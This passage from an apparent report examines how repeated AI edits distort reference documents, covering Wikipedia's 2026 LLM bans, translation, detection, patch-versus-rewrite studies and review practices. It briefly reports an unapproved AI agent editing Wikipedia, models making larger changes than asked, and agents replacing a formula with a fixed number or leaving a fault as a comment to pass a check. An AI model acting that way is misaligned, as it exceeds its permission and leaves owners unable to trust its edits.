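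Wikipedia's editors let OKA continue, but any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA has since added a step in which a second model compares each translation with the original. This could catch a swapped source, but not an error in the original article. Zimmermann reported good initial results without giving figures.

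Korean Wikipedia had a better experience with translation. One of its editors built WikiVault, which uses a model to translate English articles or draft new ones. It keeps links and citation templates in order and lets the editor revise the result before publishing. Song and colleagues studied the tool's first ten months, using edit records and interviews with 10 of its 55 users. The 55 users, most of them experienced editors, used it to produce 11.1% of the edition's new articles and 27.0% of all added content. The articles were longer and more widely read.

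These figures measure output and readership, not accuracy. Output alone is a poor measure of success. Articles began to arrive faster than the community could review them, so editors organised extra reviews and eventually limited the use of the tool. Translation also carried over English editors' decisions about what to cover and how to present it. This can happen even when a translation is perfectly accurate, and a source check wouldn't detect it.

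An edition with only a few active editors would find it harder to organise such reviews, and it may also get worse translations. Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns that machine translation tools can make serious errors, especially in languages with little training text.

In such a language, errors can compound. Suppose fluent speakers have written 2,000 articles, and well-meaning outsiders add 8,000 of the same length using a poor translation model. If a developer then collects the edition as training text, four fifths of that text will be machine output. The next model may learn the previous model's invented words and faulty grammar and repeat them in new articles.

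This resembles model collapse, and keeping the human-written articles would help prevent it. But a developer who can't read the language may be unable to identify them. English is better protected because it has far more human text and many more readers who would notice a nonsensical sentence. The example shows only how the loop could work, because the size of the effect on real translation models depends on how much of their training text comes from Wikipedia and how well developers filter it.

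### From a ban on new articles to a ban on rewriting

English Wikipedia's first guideline on writing articles with large language models, which took effect on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), was narrow. Under it, models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", but an editor could still have a model rewrite every paragraph of an existing article.

Many editors saw that rule as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Editors accepted Lebleu's proposed replacement on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The guideline's central sentence now reads "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", followed by the exceptions.

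| What an editor asks a model to do | Barred from November 2025? | Barred from March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new article from scratch | Yes | Yes |
| Write a new section for an existing article | No | Yes |
| Rewrite an existing paragraph to make it clearer | No | Yes |
| Suggest basic copyedits to the editor's own writing | No | No, if the editor reviews them |
| Translate an article from another edition | No | No, under certain conditions |
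| Point out contradictions within an article | No | No |

The second and third rows matter most for drift. Under the old rule, one editor could use a model to make an article clearer, a second to shorten it, and a third to improve its flow. The new rule prohibits all three edits, even if nobody can show that any of them introduced an error.

The guideline advises caution even with the copyedits it permits, because "LLMs can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning", and the cited sources may then no longer support the text. In the experiments on essays, Claude Haiku similarly reversed a student's reason when asked only to correct the grammar.

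### How much copyediting is allowed

The guideline at first let editors use models to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits". This closed a loophole, since an editor could call almost any rewrite a refinement. A person must still review the suggestions, and the model still must not add content of its own.

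A June 2026 version of Wikipedia's information page limits basic copyediting to spelling, punctuation, capital letters, simple formatting and minor style changes, such as removing redundant words or splitting a very long sentence. Anything that requires substantial rephrasing counts as rewriting. The page explains Wikipedia's practices but does not have the force of a guideline.

Even this narrow exception can let certainty distortion through. For example, a model could delete "usually" from the backup specification as redundant. The edit would look like basic copyediting and add no new content, but it would change the claim. Only human review could catch the error, and the reviewer would have to know why the word was there.

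Limiting AI edits to an editor's own writing is a stronger protection. Someone who has just written a sentence has presumably just read the source, and is in the best position to notice if the model drops a qualifier such as "usually". A later editor may not have seen the source at all. The restriction also means that a passage should go through a model only while its author is working on it, not each time someone new edits the page.

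The exception for translation applies only to editors who know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation also requires them to remove any invented content and check that the translated text fairly represents the original article's sources.

This last condition requires more than comparing the translation with the original article. If a French article has already drifted from its sources, a faithful English translation will repeat the error. The translator has to consult the books and articles behind a text that somebody else wrote, which is unlikely to happen when they have two hours per article.

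Editors may put a raw machine translation in their personal workspace or in a draft if they immediately label it as needing review. They may also use models for tasks that don't produce article text. For example, an editor can ask a model to find repeated information or a mismatch between an article and its summary box, then decide what to do about it.

### Other editions

The German edition acted first, in February 2026, when almost two thirds of voters supported what heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* calls a comprehensive ban. Editors may still use AI for machine translation, error detection and research. The ban appears stricter on copyediting than the English guideline because it lets editors use AI to find errors but not to write the corrections, though heise's summary is too short to be sure. The German ban passed with a smaller majority than the English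 one.

The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, with exceptions for proofreading one's own text and for translation by someone who knows both languages, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports. Korean Wikipedia instead adopted a tool first and then set limits on it.

### How editors find and remove machine text

Volunteers do most of the work of finding AI-written text on English Wikipedia. Some of them belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, which editors set up in 2023. According to 林, they start with suspicious phrases or formatting, then check whether the citations support the text. They also look at the author's other recent edits, since someone who has pasted in one model-written passage may have pasted in more. They can use a search tool to find out who added a particular sentence and when.

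The first step only selects what to check. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, the share of accusations that are false depends on how common AI-generated articles are.

| Articles examined | Written by a model | Correctly identified | Human articles wrongly identified | Share of identifications that are wrong |
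|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1,000 that already look suspicious | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The table assumes that the reader is right 90% of the time about both kinds of article. If the articles were chosen at random, two out of three accusations would be false. This supports the guideline's rule that style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor, since some people write like a language model. Administrators should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the editor has recently done.

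Deleting an article on Wikipedia normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, the English edition added criterion G15, a faster way to delete machine-written pages that nobody has reviewed. It requires clear evidence, such as a phrase addressed to the chatbot's user that the editor forgot to remove. A high score from an AI detector is not enough. According to the information page, the technical conditions for G15 are seldom met, and editors should not rely on it as their main remedy.

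The more important change may be to the burden of proof. If it is certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage, editors can act without identifying a false statement in it. The person who added the passage, or who wants to restore it, has to show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies. But the information page says that the origin of a text is very often uncertain.

Software now catches some AI-generated edits as they happen. English Wikipedia has had an automatic filter for possible AI-generated text since December 2025. In September 2026 it added another for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Since 24 September, its visual editor has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. These tools look for traces left by careless copying, so someone who retypes a model's sentence or removes the hidden data first won't see the warning.

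### Agents that edit on their own

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but each needs approval and a human supervisor. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist, which editors suspected of being an AI agent, created several articles and edited other pages. Wikipedia later blocked it for editing without permission, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026).

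The case came up while editors were considering the new guideline. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person, even one who uses a model. An agent can also make its next edit to an existing article before anyone has looked at the last, whereas a person who pastes in a model's rewrite has at least one chance to compare it with the old text.

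Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, took a similar view in June. He acknowledged that newer models invent less, but called the remaining problem "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He would not let AI edit articles directly, but he saw a use for agents that alert editors to news on niche subjects they might otherwise miss. This would help with stale articles without giving a model control of the text.

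### The case for the ban

The best argument for the ban is that checking a chatbot's article takes much longer than generating it. Suppose a chatbot writes an article with 30 cited claims in one minute, and an editor needs ten minutes to find and read the source for each claim. Checking the article would take five hours. Wiki Education reports that its staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than their authors had probably spent creating them, and that the staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in less time.

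Without a ban, Wikipedia's volunteer editors would have to find specific errors in a text before they could remove it, even if its author had read neither the text nor its sources. The ban returns the work of checking to the author. According to 404 Media, a growing share of reports to administrators before the vote concerned problems with language models, and editors were overwhelmed.

"Don't use a model to write this" is also easier to explain and follow than "make sure the model's citations are accurate", especially for someone making a first edit. Most people who paste in a chatbot's answer mean well, and the answer looks like a proper article with footnotes. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the guideline for being simple and clear.

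Nobody has shown how often a model damages an existing Wikipedia article by rewriting it. But rewriting a sentence that is already accurate usually improves its style only slightly, while a lost qualification can mislead every later reader, so even a low rate of damage could mean the rewrites do more harm than good. The case against rewriting is weaker for an article so confusing that readers misunderstand it, because a careful rewrite could prevent more errors than it causes.

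Some supporters also value human writing in itself. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content. A human-written encyclopedia also has practical value because AI developers train models on it.

### The case against it

One objection is that the ban applies to how a text was made, while readers care whether it is accurate. An expert might draft a paragraph with a model, check every sentence against its source, and end up with something better than a careless human draft. The guideline prohibits only the expert's paragraph. Wiki Education is more flexible and allows flagged text back if the author can quote the source passage that supports each claim.

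Supporters could reply that few authors verify their text and that a reviewer can't tell which ones have. When Wiki Education asked instructors to verify students' flagged text, many concluded that the chatbots' citations were unreliable. That is a good reason to distrust unverified text, but it doesn't show that verified text is harmful.

The Korean results suggest what Wikipedia editions might lose under a ban. The English guideline would permit WikiVault's translations if editors met its conditions, but not the tool's drafts of new articles. English Wikipedia has less to gain from this kind of tool than Korean Wikipedia because it has many more editors and can't fill its gaps by translating from a larger edition. Small editions would lose the most under a strict ban, but they also have the fewest people to check a model's output.

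A ban may make the remaining use of models harder to see. WikiVault tags every edit made with it, so Korean editors can find and recheck those edits if they discover a recurring error. On English Wikipedia, people are supposed to say in the edit summary if they used a model, but someone who used one for a prohibited rewrite now has a reason not to. If that rewrite turns out to have changed the article's meaning, editors will have no tag they can use to find similar edits.

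Other critics think the guideline is too permissive. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked its spirit but didn't think it was strict enough. A rule without the copyediting exception would be simpler, and editors wouldn't have to argue about whether a change was basic. But it would be almost impossible to enforce, since a detector can't distinguish a comma that a model suggested from one that a person added.

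### Has the ban worked?

The clearest improvement began before the ban. In autumn 2025, Wiki Education began warning participants and monitoring their edits with Pangram. The share of student-added content that Pangram flagged had peaked that spring and then fell each term, to just above 10% by mid-2026.

Participants still triggered 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, but only 314 (22%) involved live articles. Most came from practice pages and early exercises. Of the 6,357 new editors that autumn, 5% had an alert for a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend.

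The guidance probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there was no comparison group and the 25% is a projection. Some participants may have learned to disguise model-written text instead of writing their own. Wiki Education can't rule this out because it doesn't know how many texts Pangram misses, and it notes that tools for making AI text look human are improving.

Unlike most editors, the participants also had training modules, automatic emails, an instructor and staff who removed problematic text. Someone who pastes a ChatGPT answer into Wikipedia on their own has none of these and may never have heard of the guideline. The decline therefore shows what a ban might achieve with close supervision, but it is weak evidence of the guideline's effect without it.

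No published comparison of articles before and after March 2026 appears to exist for English Wikipedia as a whole. It would be hard to attribute any difference to the guideline's ban, because the models improved over the same months and the citation filter and paste warning were added in September. A fall in detector flags could mean that people were using models less or hiding their use better. Because small rewrites seldom trigger a detector, even a fall caused by less use would mostly reflect new text. To find out whether the ban protects existing articles, someone would have to sample revised passages from before and after it and compare each with its sources.

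## Does changing only the necessary lines prevent drift?

English Wikipedia protects its articles by restricting the tasks editors may give a model. A team that still wants models to maintain its pages can instead limit how much of a page each edit can change.

Suppose a page has 200 sentences and two need correcting. In a full rewrite, the model outputs all 200, so it must also copy the 198 that should stay the same. In a patch, it outputs only the two new sentences and says where they belong, and an ordinary program inserts them without touching the rest.

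If the model accidentally changes one in every 1,000 sentences it copies, a full rewrite has an 18% chance of changing at least one of the 198 sentences that should stay the same (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁸). Over 20 such rewrites, the chance rises to 98%, with about four accidental changes on average. Using 20 patches instead avoids all of these copying errors, but with either method the model can still make mistakes in the 40 sentences it changes on purpose.

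The backup specification at the start of this report shows how much that last risk matters. Each of the four edits changed a single sentence, so an editor could have made them all as patches. The specification would still have ended up promising that every restore finishes within 30 minutes, because a patch protects the text around an edit but not the sentence being edited.

A patch can also change the wrong place. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) examines this risk with models that fill gaps in a text instead of writing it from left to right. It reports that widening a gap made the models regenerate code that had been correct, and the result could fail even when the gap covered everything that needed changing. But a narrow gap only helps if it is in the right place. In a small test on 64 wiki sentences, as with code, results differed between edits at a known location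 and edits where the model had to predict the location.

*Reviser* (2026) compares rewriting prose with making separate edits to it, using small models of 100 and 300 million parameters. When the task was to make a text more neutral, the rewriting models changed wording they should have kept. They scored 49.0 and 57.2 on a measure of whether a revision keeps, adds and removes the right words, while the editing models scored 66.5 and 68.7. Returning the text unchanged would have scored 69.1, so the editing models' advantage may come mostly from changing less. The rewriting models did better on a test of grammar correction.

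### Rejected patches and misplaced patches

Laban and colleagues found that basic file tools didn't reduce the damage in long editing tests, but their models had no tool for replacing a single passage. Davineni (2026) compared patches and rewrites more directly in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, using configuration files that tell a computer system how to run its programs. Each of the 83 tasks required changing one value, such as a program's memory limit, and each model attempted every task five times.

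In one method, the model rewrote the whole file. In another, it wrote a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, with line numbers and some surrounding text. In a field edit, the model named only the program, the setting and the new value, and ordinary software found the old value and replaced only those characters. The table shows the results for the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.

| Method | Correct | Wrong result | Rejected |
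|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of the whole file | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Diff, exact match required | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Diff, line numbers ignored but text must match one place | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Diff, approximate match allowed | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Field edit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the rejected diffs had the right content but the wrong line numbers. GNU patch, the standard tool used for the approximate matches, accepted nearly all of them but put some changes in the wrong place without reporting an error. This can happen because many programs in the file have identical settings. If a diff raises a processor allowance from 100 to 200 units, its lines may match several programs equally well.

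Manuals have the same problem when "The default is 30 seconds" appears under several settings. A misplaced patch would then change the wrong setting and leave the right one out of date, while a rejected patch only has to be tried again. The option that requires the text to match exactly one place therefore seems the best way to apply diffs to a reference document, even though it rejected about a third of them.

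The perfect score for field edits shows only that the software could replace a value when given the correct setting and new value. Davineni supplied both, so the test did not involve a model. A model could still choose the wrong value. Most prose has no named fields, but many reference documents contain tables, version numbers and summary boxes that would suit this method.

Whole-file rewriting was far more accurate than diffs for Claude Sonnet 5, but not for the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, which got only 2.4% of its rewrites right and made unrequested changes in nearly all the others. Claude's rewrites failed ten times across six tasks, but it completed each of those tasks correctly on at least one other attempt, so someone who tried such a request once could easily conclude that it was safe.

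If every rewrite had an independent 97.6% chance of success, about 62% of files would get through 20 edits without an error. The real figure could be quite different, because the failures were concentrated in a few tasks and about 80 of the 83 tasks used the same file. The study also didn't apply one edit to the result of another.

A full rewrite can also be too long for the model's output limit. In an early run, Davineni capped the output at 4,000 tokens, although the main file was about 9,300 tokens long. The cap cut off Claude's rewrites, so Claude's success rate appeared to be 2.4%. If a company's editing software had the same cap, rewrites of its longer pages would lose their endings, whereas a 200-token patch would fit easily.

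### Checking a patch before keeping it

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes an editing tool for scientific manuscripts that checks each patch. The model selects a range of at most 40 lines and supplies the replacement. The tool then builds the document and checks that every citation appears in an approved list or the existing text, and that every experimental number appears in a log. If a check fails, the tool restores the last good version.

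In tests with 24 short manuscripts and eight kinds of fault, Yang compared PatchWrite with a section rewrite programmed to change an unrelated statement from "12 layers" to "16 layers". The rewrite made that change in all 192 cases, while PatchWrite preserved the statement every time. The tests show that a document can build successfully with a wrong number in it, but not how often a model would introduce one.

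A second test used a real model, Qwen3.7-plus, which proposed an acceptable patch in 75% of cases. In all 48 failures, the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the tool doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn the line into a hidden comment instead, the tool accepted every patch, but only 84.9% passed a strict check that the fault was gone. Some that failed had left the faulty command in the file as a harmless comment.

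A different model, Kimi K2.6, produced acceptable patches in 87.5% of cases, and nearly all its failures involved a fault that the new instruction didn't mention. These failures require an extra attempt and, more importantly, make the tool fall back to rewriting the whole section. A team could believe it was using patches while the hardest edits still went through full rewrites. The safer fallback is to leave the document unchanged and ask a person.

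The checks can also miss a misused citation. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same manuscript, but the real one supported a different claim. The tool accepted it because the citation was on the list. Yang, who works for the company that uses PatchWrite in its product, acknowledges that the tool can't verify whether a source supports a particular sentence.

### What happens over hundreds of updates?

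Apart from the long editing tests by Laban and colleagues, the studies above covered single edits. The best evidence on how patches and rewrites compare over a long series of edits comes from the notes that agents keep to help with later tasks. A model revises these notes repeatedly, and errors in them affect those later tasks, though they aren't reference documents in the usual sense.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, coined the term "context collapse" after following one set of notes that a model fully rewrote at every step. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent completed 66.7% of its tasks. The next rewrite reduced the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

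One case can't show how often such collapses happen, but this one fits the pattern of rare, large failures that Laban and colleagues found.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues proposed keeping the notes as separate numbered items. A model writes only new or changed items, and ordinary software merges them into the collection. One bad response can then damage an item, but it can't shrink the notes from 18,000 tokens to 122.

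In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of updating matters. They gave GPT-5.4 a stream of solved visual puzzles and had it record general lessons after each one. After 400 updates, they measured how many new puzzles it could solve using those lessons.

| What the model could do at each update | Puzzles solved |
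|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions instead of lessons | 76.6% |

The model solved 38.6% without any lessons or solutions, so 400 rounds of rewriting had left the lessons nearly useless. The difference between the first two rows may be noise, since results for rewriting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The gap between rewriting and the add-or-delete method is much larger, so deleting a bad lesson apparently did less harm than trying to improve it.

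Hiding the old lessons helped further, presumably because the model could no longer build on earlier mistakes. But this would be a poor way to maintain a wiki, since an editor who can't see a page will repeat what it already contains. When the experiment used larger batches of puzzles, hiding the old lessons produced nearly five times as many entries, and the collection eventually became too long for the model to read.

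Incremental updates didn't completely solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested seven published note-keeping systems, including the one from *Agentic Context Engineering*, and each one's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. When GPT-5.5 could freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes, its success rate rose to 80% but still dropped to 68% by the 400th step. A general lesson is easier to distort than a fact such as a date, so these percentages don't predict how fast a manual would deteriorate.

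Skill libraries have a similar weakness, since a series of small edits can keep changing the same rule to suit the latest case.

### Models often make small repairs too large

A patch protects the rest of a document only if the model keeps the patch short. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing by putting one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions. Because they had added the bugs, they knew the smallest repair for each function.

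In one example, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks on the input and code to leave out missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests, so they would have scored equally on a measure of success alone.

The study measures unnecessary change as

excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(smallest repair, buggy version)

Here d is the number of words and symbols that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 words and symbols, and the smallest repair changes one of them. If the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The leading models had an average excess of 0.195, so needless changes typically affected about a fifth of the function.

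Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average unnecessary change to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, one of the models that over-edited most, unnecessary change fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The request is an easy improvement, but about two thirds of the unnecessary change remained on average. Using a larger model or giving it more time to reason did not reliably help.

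In a review of 530 heavily over-edited code repairs, all of which had passed their tests, GPT-5.5 labelled 64.2% as adding broad checks or fallbacks and 34.7% as changing the function's outputs or side effects. A model that fixes a typo in a manual could similarly add a plausible warning or alter a promise, and a reader who checked only the typo would accept the edit.

Some developers of coding agents already try to prevent this habit. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of 11 agents and found that six had instructed the model not to do more than the user asked. Mistral's agent, for example, warns that "redundant-looking code may be load-bearing". Similarly, the word "usually" in a specification may look redundant but be necessary to its meaning. OpenAI removed its instruction from the prompt for GPT-5.5. Barbaste and colleagues suggest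 that newer models follow such rules without being told, but GPT-5.5's results in the repair study are a reason to keep the instructions.

Training can reduce over-editing further. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate minimal repairs. It fixed 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had seen in training but only 45.8% of unfamiliar kinds, and it became worse at programming in general. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, worked better. A successful repair earned

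reward = 0.1 − excess

and a failed one earned −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than no repair at all. The resulting model fixed 78.2% of unfamiliar bugs with an average excess of only 0.050, and it kept its general programming ability.

These results come from functions averaging about ten lines, with one repair each. Similar training would likely help with prose, but this is unproven, and prose has no such tests to determine the reward.

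### A small edit can still damage the file

An edit that appears to change only a few lines may affect other parts of the file. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files that refer to one another. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked a document, made a correct change to one of those files and repacked it. The software could rename labels in the process, even though other parts still referred to them. Word might then reject the document or silently discard the changes.

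OfficeEditBench, the benchmark in *The Last Mile Is the File*, checks whether an agent made the requested change and preserved everything else. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but passed only 42 tasks in full. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet called Lists had become visible. This may be harmless in some spreadsheets, but a hidden sheet can contain material its owner didn't want colleagues or customers to see.

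None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required linked changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. At least 92% of the results were still valid files, so opening them would reveal little about the errors. The automatic checks may have been too strict in some cases. They rejected one chart value for being more precise than the reference answer, and nobody has compared their verdicts with human judgments.

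Three medium-difficulty cases show more serious problems. In one, a spreadsheet showed the correct average, but the figure no longer changed with the source data, reportedly because the agent had replaced the formula with a fixed number. In another, the agent changed the definition of a late flight to one delayed by at least 15 minutes but left a 15-minute delay labelled as on time. In the third, it changed a deadline as requested but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant.

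*DocOps* also found agents damaging formulas, styles and protected content while making local edits. Comparing the visible text would miss many of these changes, including the lost formula.

### When a patch leaves a contradiction

The late-flight case has a different cause from the hidden-worksheet case. The agent changed too little, because it didn't update the sentences that depended on the new definition. A model rewriting the whole document might fix those sentences, but a patch that covers only the definition can't.

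*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a map of the document. A model first records which passages refer to one another, which ones a reader needs to understand others, and which cover related topics. When somebody requests an edit, the system follows these links from the target passage and gives the model the passages it finds, usually 10% to 15% of the document. After the edit, the system checks that references still point to something that exists and that terms are consistent, then updates the map.

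On 1,900 test cases, an average of 56% of results across six models were consistent when the model could read the entire document but changed only the targeted section. Seeing the other passages was not enough to make the model keep them consistent. The system that tracked dependencies raised the average to 76%. Without that tracking, its consistency fell to 62%, which suggests that tracking dependencies accounts for much of the improvement.

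Consistency depended heavily on the kind of edit. It was 85% to 88% for improving a passage, updating something that other sections refer to, adding material, and making three to five dependent edits in a row, but only 54% for moving or renumbering sections.

LEDGER's measure of consistency covers references, terminology and structure, but not factual accuracy. If someone changes a correct 30-minute limit to 3 minutes, the system could help spread the wrong figure to every section that mentions it. The model that creates the dependency map may also miss unstated dependencies, leaving the map incomplete. If an editor changes the document without using the system, the map will no longer match it.

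### Which edits suit a patch?

Patches work best when an editor can say in advance which words should change.

| Task | Can a patch do it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a date or version number | Yes | Another passage may depend on the old value |
| Rename a product throughout a manual | Yes, with one patch for each mention | Quotations and notes on old versions should keep the old name |
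| Add a newly discovered exception | Yes | A summary elsewhere may still say "always" |
| Move a section | Mostly, if a program moves the text unchanged | "As described above" may now point the wrong way |
| Merge two overlapping pages | Only in part | The pages may differ in a detail that looks like repetition |
| Shorten a page or adapt it for beginners | No | Any sentence can lose a fact or a qualification |
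| Translate a page | No | Every sentence is new |

Reorganising a page falls between the two extremes. If the sections only need a different order, the model can specify that order and a program can move the text. The model then has to write only new headings, transitions and cross-references, without copying any existing sentences. But if three sections explain the same procedure in slightly different ways, somebody has to decide which differences matter and write a new explanation. Splitting this task into many small patches would make each change look modest, but it wouldn't make those decisions any safer.

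No study appears to have repeatedly revised the same manual or wiki page using both patches and full rewrites, then checked the facts. The case for patching reference documents therefore rests on simple arithmetic, tests of single edits, and the experiments with agents' notes. Still, making a model copy the whole page has little benefit for routine corrections.

A team can also allow wider rewrites but keep them rare. If a model rewrites the whole 200-sentence page every week, it writes out each sentence 52 times a year. If it instead patches two sentences a week and reorganises the page once a year, it writes out each sentence about 1.5 times a year on average.

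## Which review practices catch distortion before it accumulates?

A patch limits how much of a page a model can damage, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the changed sentence is right. The errors a reviewer can find depend largely on what they compare the new text with.

Suppose a company's manual has a rule about restarting a server. Someone wrote it after an engineer restarted the server while a colleague was moving data, and the company lost a day's orders. The rule then goes through four edits.

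| Version | Text | The editor's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the duty engineer may restart the server, and only after a backup. | |
| 1 | The duty engineer may restart the server after a backup. | "Only" appears twice and adds little. |
| 2 | An engineer may restart the server after a backup. | New staff don't know the term "duty engineer". |
| 3 | Engineers may restart the server. Backups run every night. | Backups are now automatic. |
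| 4 | If the server is slow, any engineer can restart it. | Readers want to know when to restart it, and backups have their own page. |

A reviewer who reads only version 4 sees clear advice and no sign that anything is missing. Comparing it with version 3 shows that the latest revision added a useful condition and removed a remark that belongs on another page. Comparing it with version 0 shows that any engineer can now do what only one person could do before, and without making a backup first. Checking the source, in this case the accident report, also shows why that matters.

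The reviewer who approved each edit separately made no obvious mistake. If D measures how much two versions differ in meaning, then

D(v₀, vₙ) ≤ D(v₀, v₁) + D(v₁, v₂) + … + D(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

A reviewer who approves any edit that changes the meaning by up to 2% can approve a total change of up to 40% over 20 edits. The total will usually be smaller because some edits cancel out, but edits that all shift the meaning in the same direction can come close to 40%.

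Comparing the page with an old approved version avoids this problem but takes longer, because the differences also include legitimate updates. Editors can record the evidence for each deliberate change so that reviewers only have to investigate the unexplained ones. But if the team approves each new version after reading only the latest difference, the approved version used for comparison will drift along with the page.

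A reviewer who checks each claim on the page against its source will miss a deleted warning, because there is no claim left to check. To find it, the reviewer also has to go through the source and check whether its facts appear on the page.

### How often do people catch errors?

No study appears to have measured how often people catch errors in a model's edits to a manual or wiki page. The closest figure comes from medicine, where Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The physicians noticed missing information about as often as factual errors. Editors might catch more errors if the changed words were highlighted, since they would have less text to search, but nobody seems to have tested that.

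Reviewers may also relax after a run of good work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

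Rating an image differs from checking a sentence, so the effect may not be the same size when reviewing text. But the order of events was similar in the long editing tests, where a model often made several clean edits before a disastrous one.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, discusses an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. Lijo points out that they might also have checked less because little depended on the answer.

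### How much checking is worthwhile?

Lijo also offers a mathematical model of checking. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing an error during review costs R minutes, while one that gets through costs c minutes later. The checking time that minimises the total cost is

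V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and about 0.85% will still go out with an error. If the reviewer believes only 1% contain an error, they will spend less than a minute on each, and 8.5% will still go out with an error. This saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per draft, but the total time everyone spends, including later repairs, rises by 33.5 minutes per draft.

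For a shared page, c includes the time of every reader the error misleads, so a page that thousands of people use deserves more checking than the same text in a private draft. The formula also implies that a better AI may not make the published text more accurate. While the AI's error rate stays above q†, a reviewer following the formula checks less as the AI improves, and the same share of drafts is published with an error.

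There is less evidence about volume. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If each review also takes 109 minutes, a team that reviews everything can work at most 3.7 times as fast as it would without the model, however quickly the model writes.

If models submit 50 edits a day and a team can check only 20, the backlog will reach 900 edits after 30 days. The team must then leave readers with outdated pages, publish unchecked edits, or check each edit more hastily. No study appears to have measured how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls as they rush.

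### Approving edits before readers see them

Several editions of Wikipedia have tried FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits from new or unregistered users for approval and shows readers the last approved version of a page in the meantime. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared activity on 17 editions in the year before and the year after each one introduced the software.

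Readers saw far fewer bad edits. The monthly number of visible edits that someone later undid fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall, and by almost 1.8 among users whose edits had to wait. The quality of edits did not clearly improve, so the queue mainly kept bad edits out of sight. Newcomers were only slightly less likely to return.

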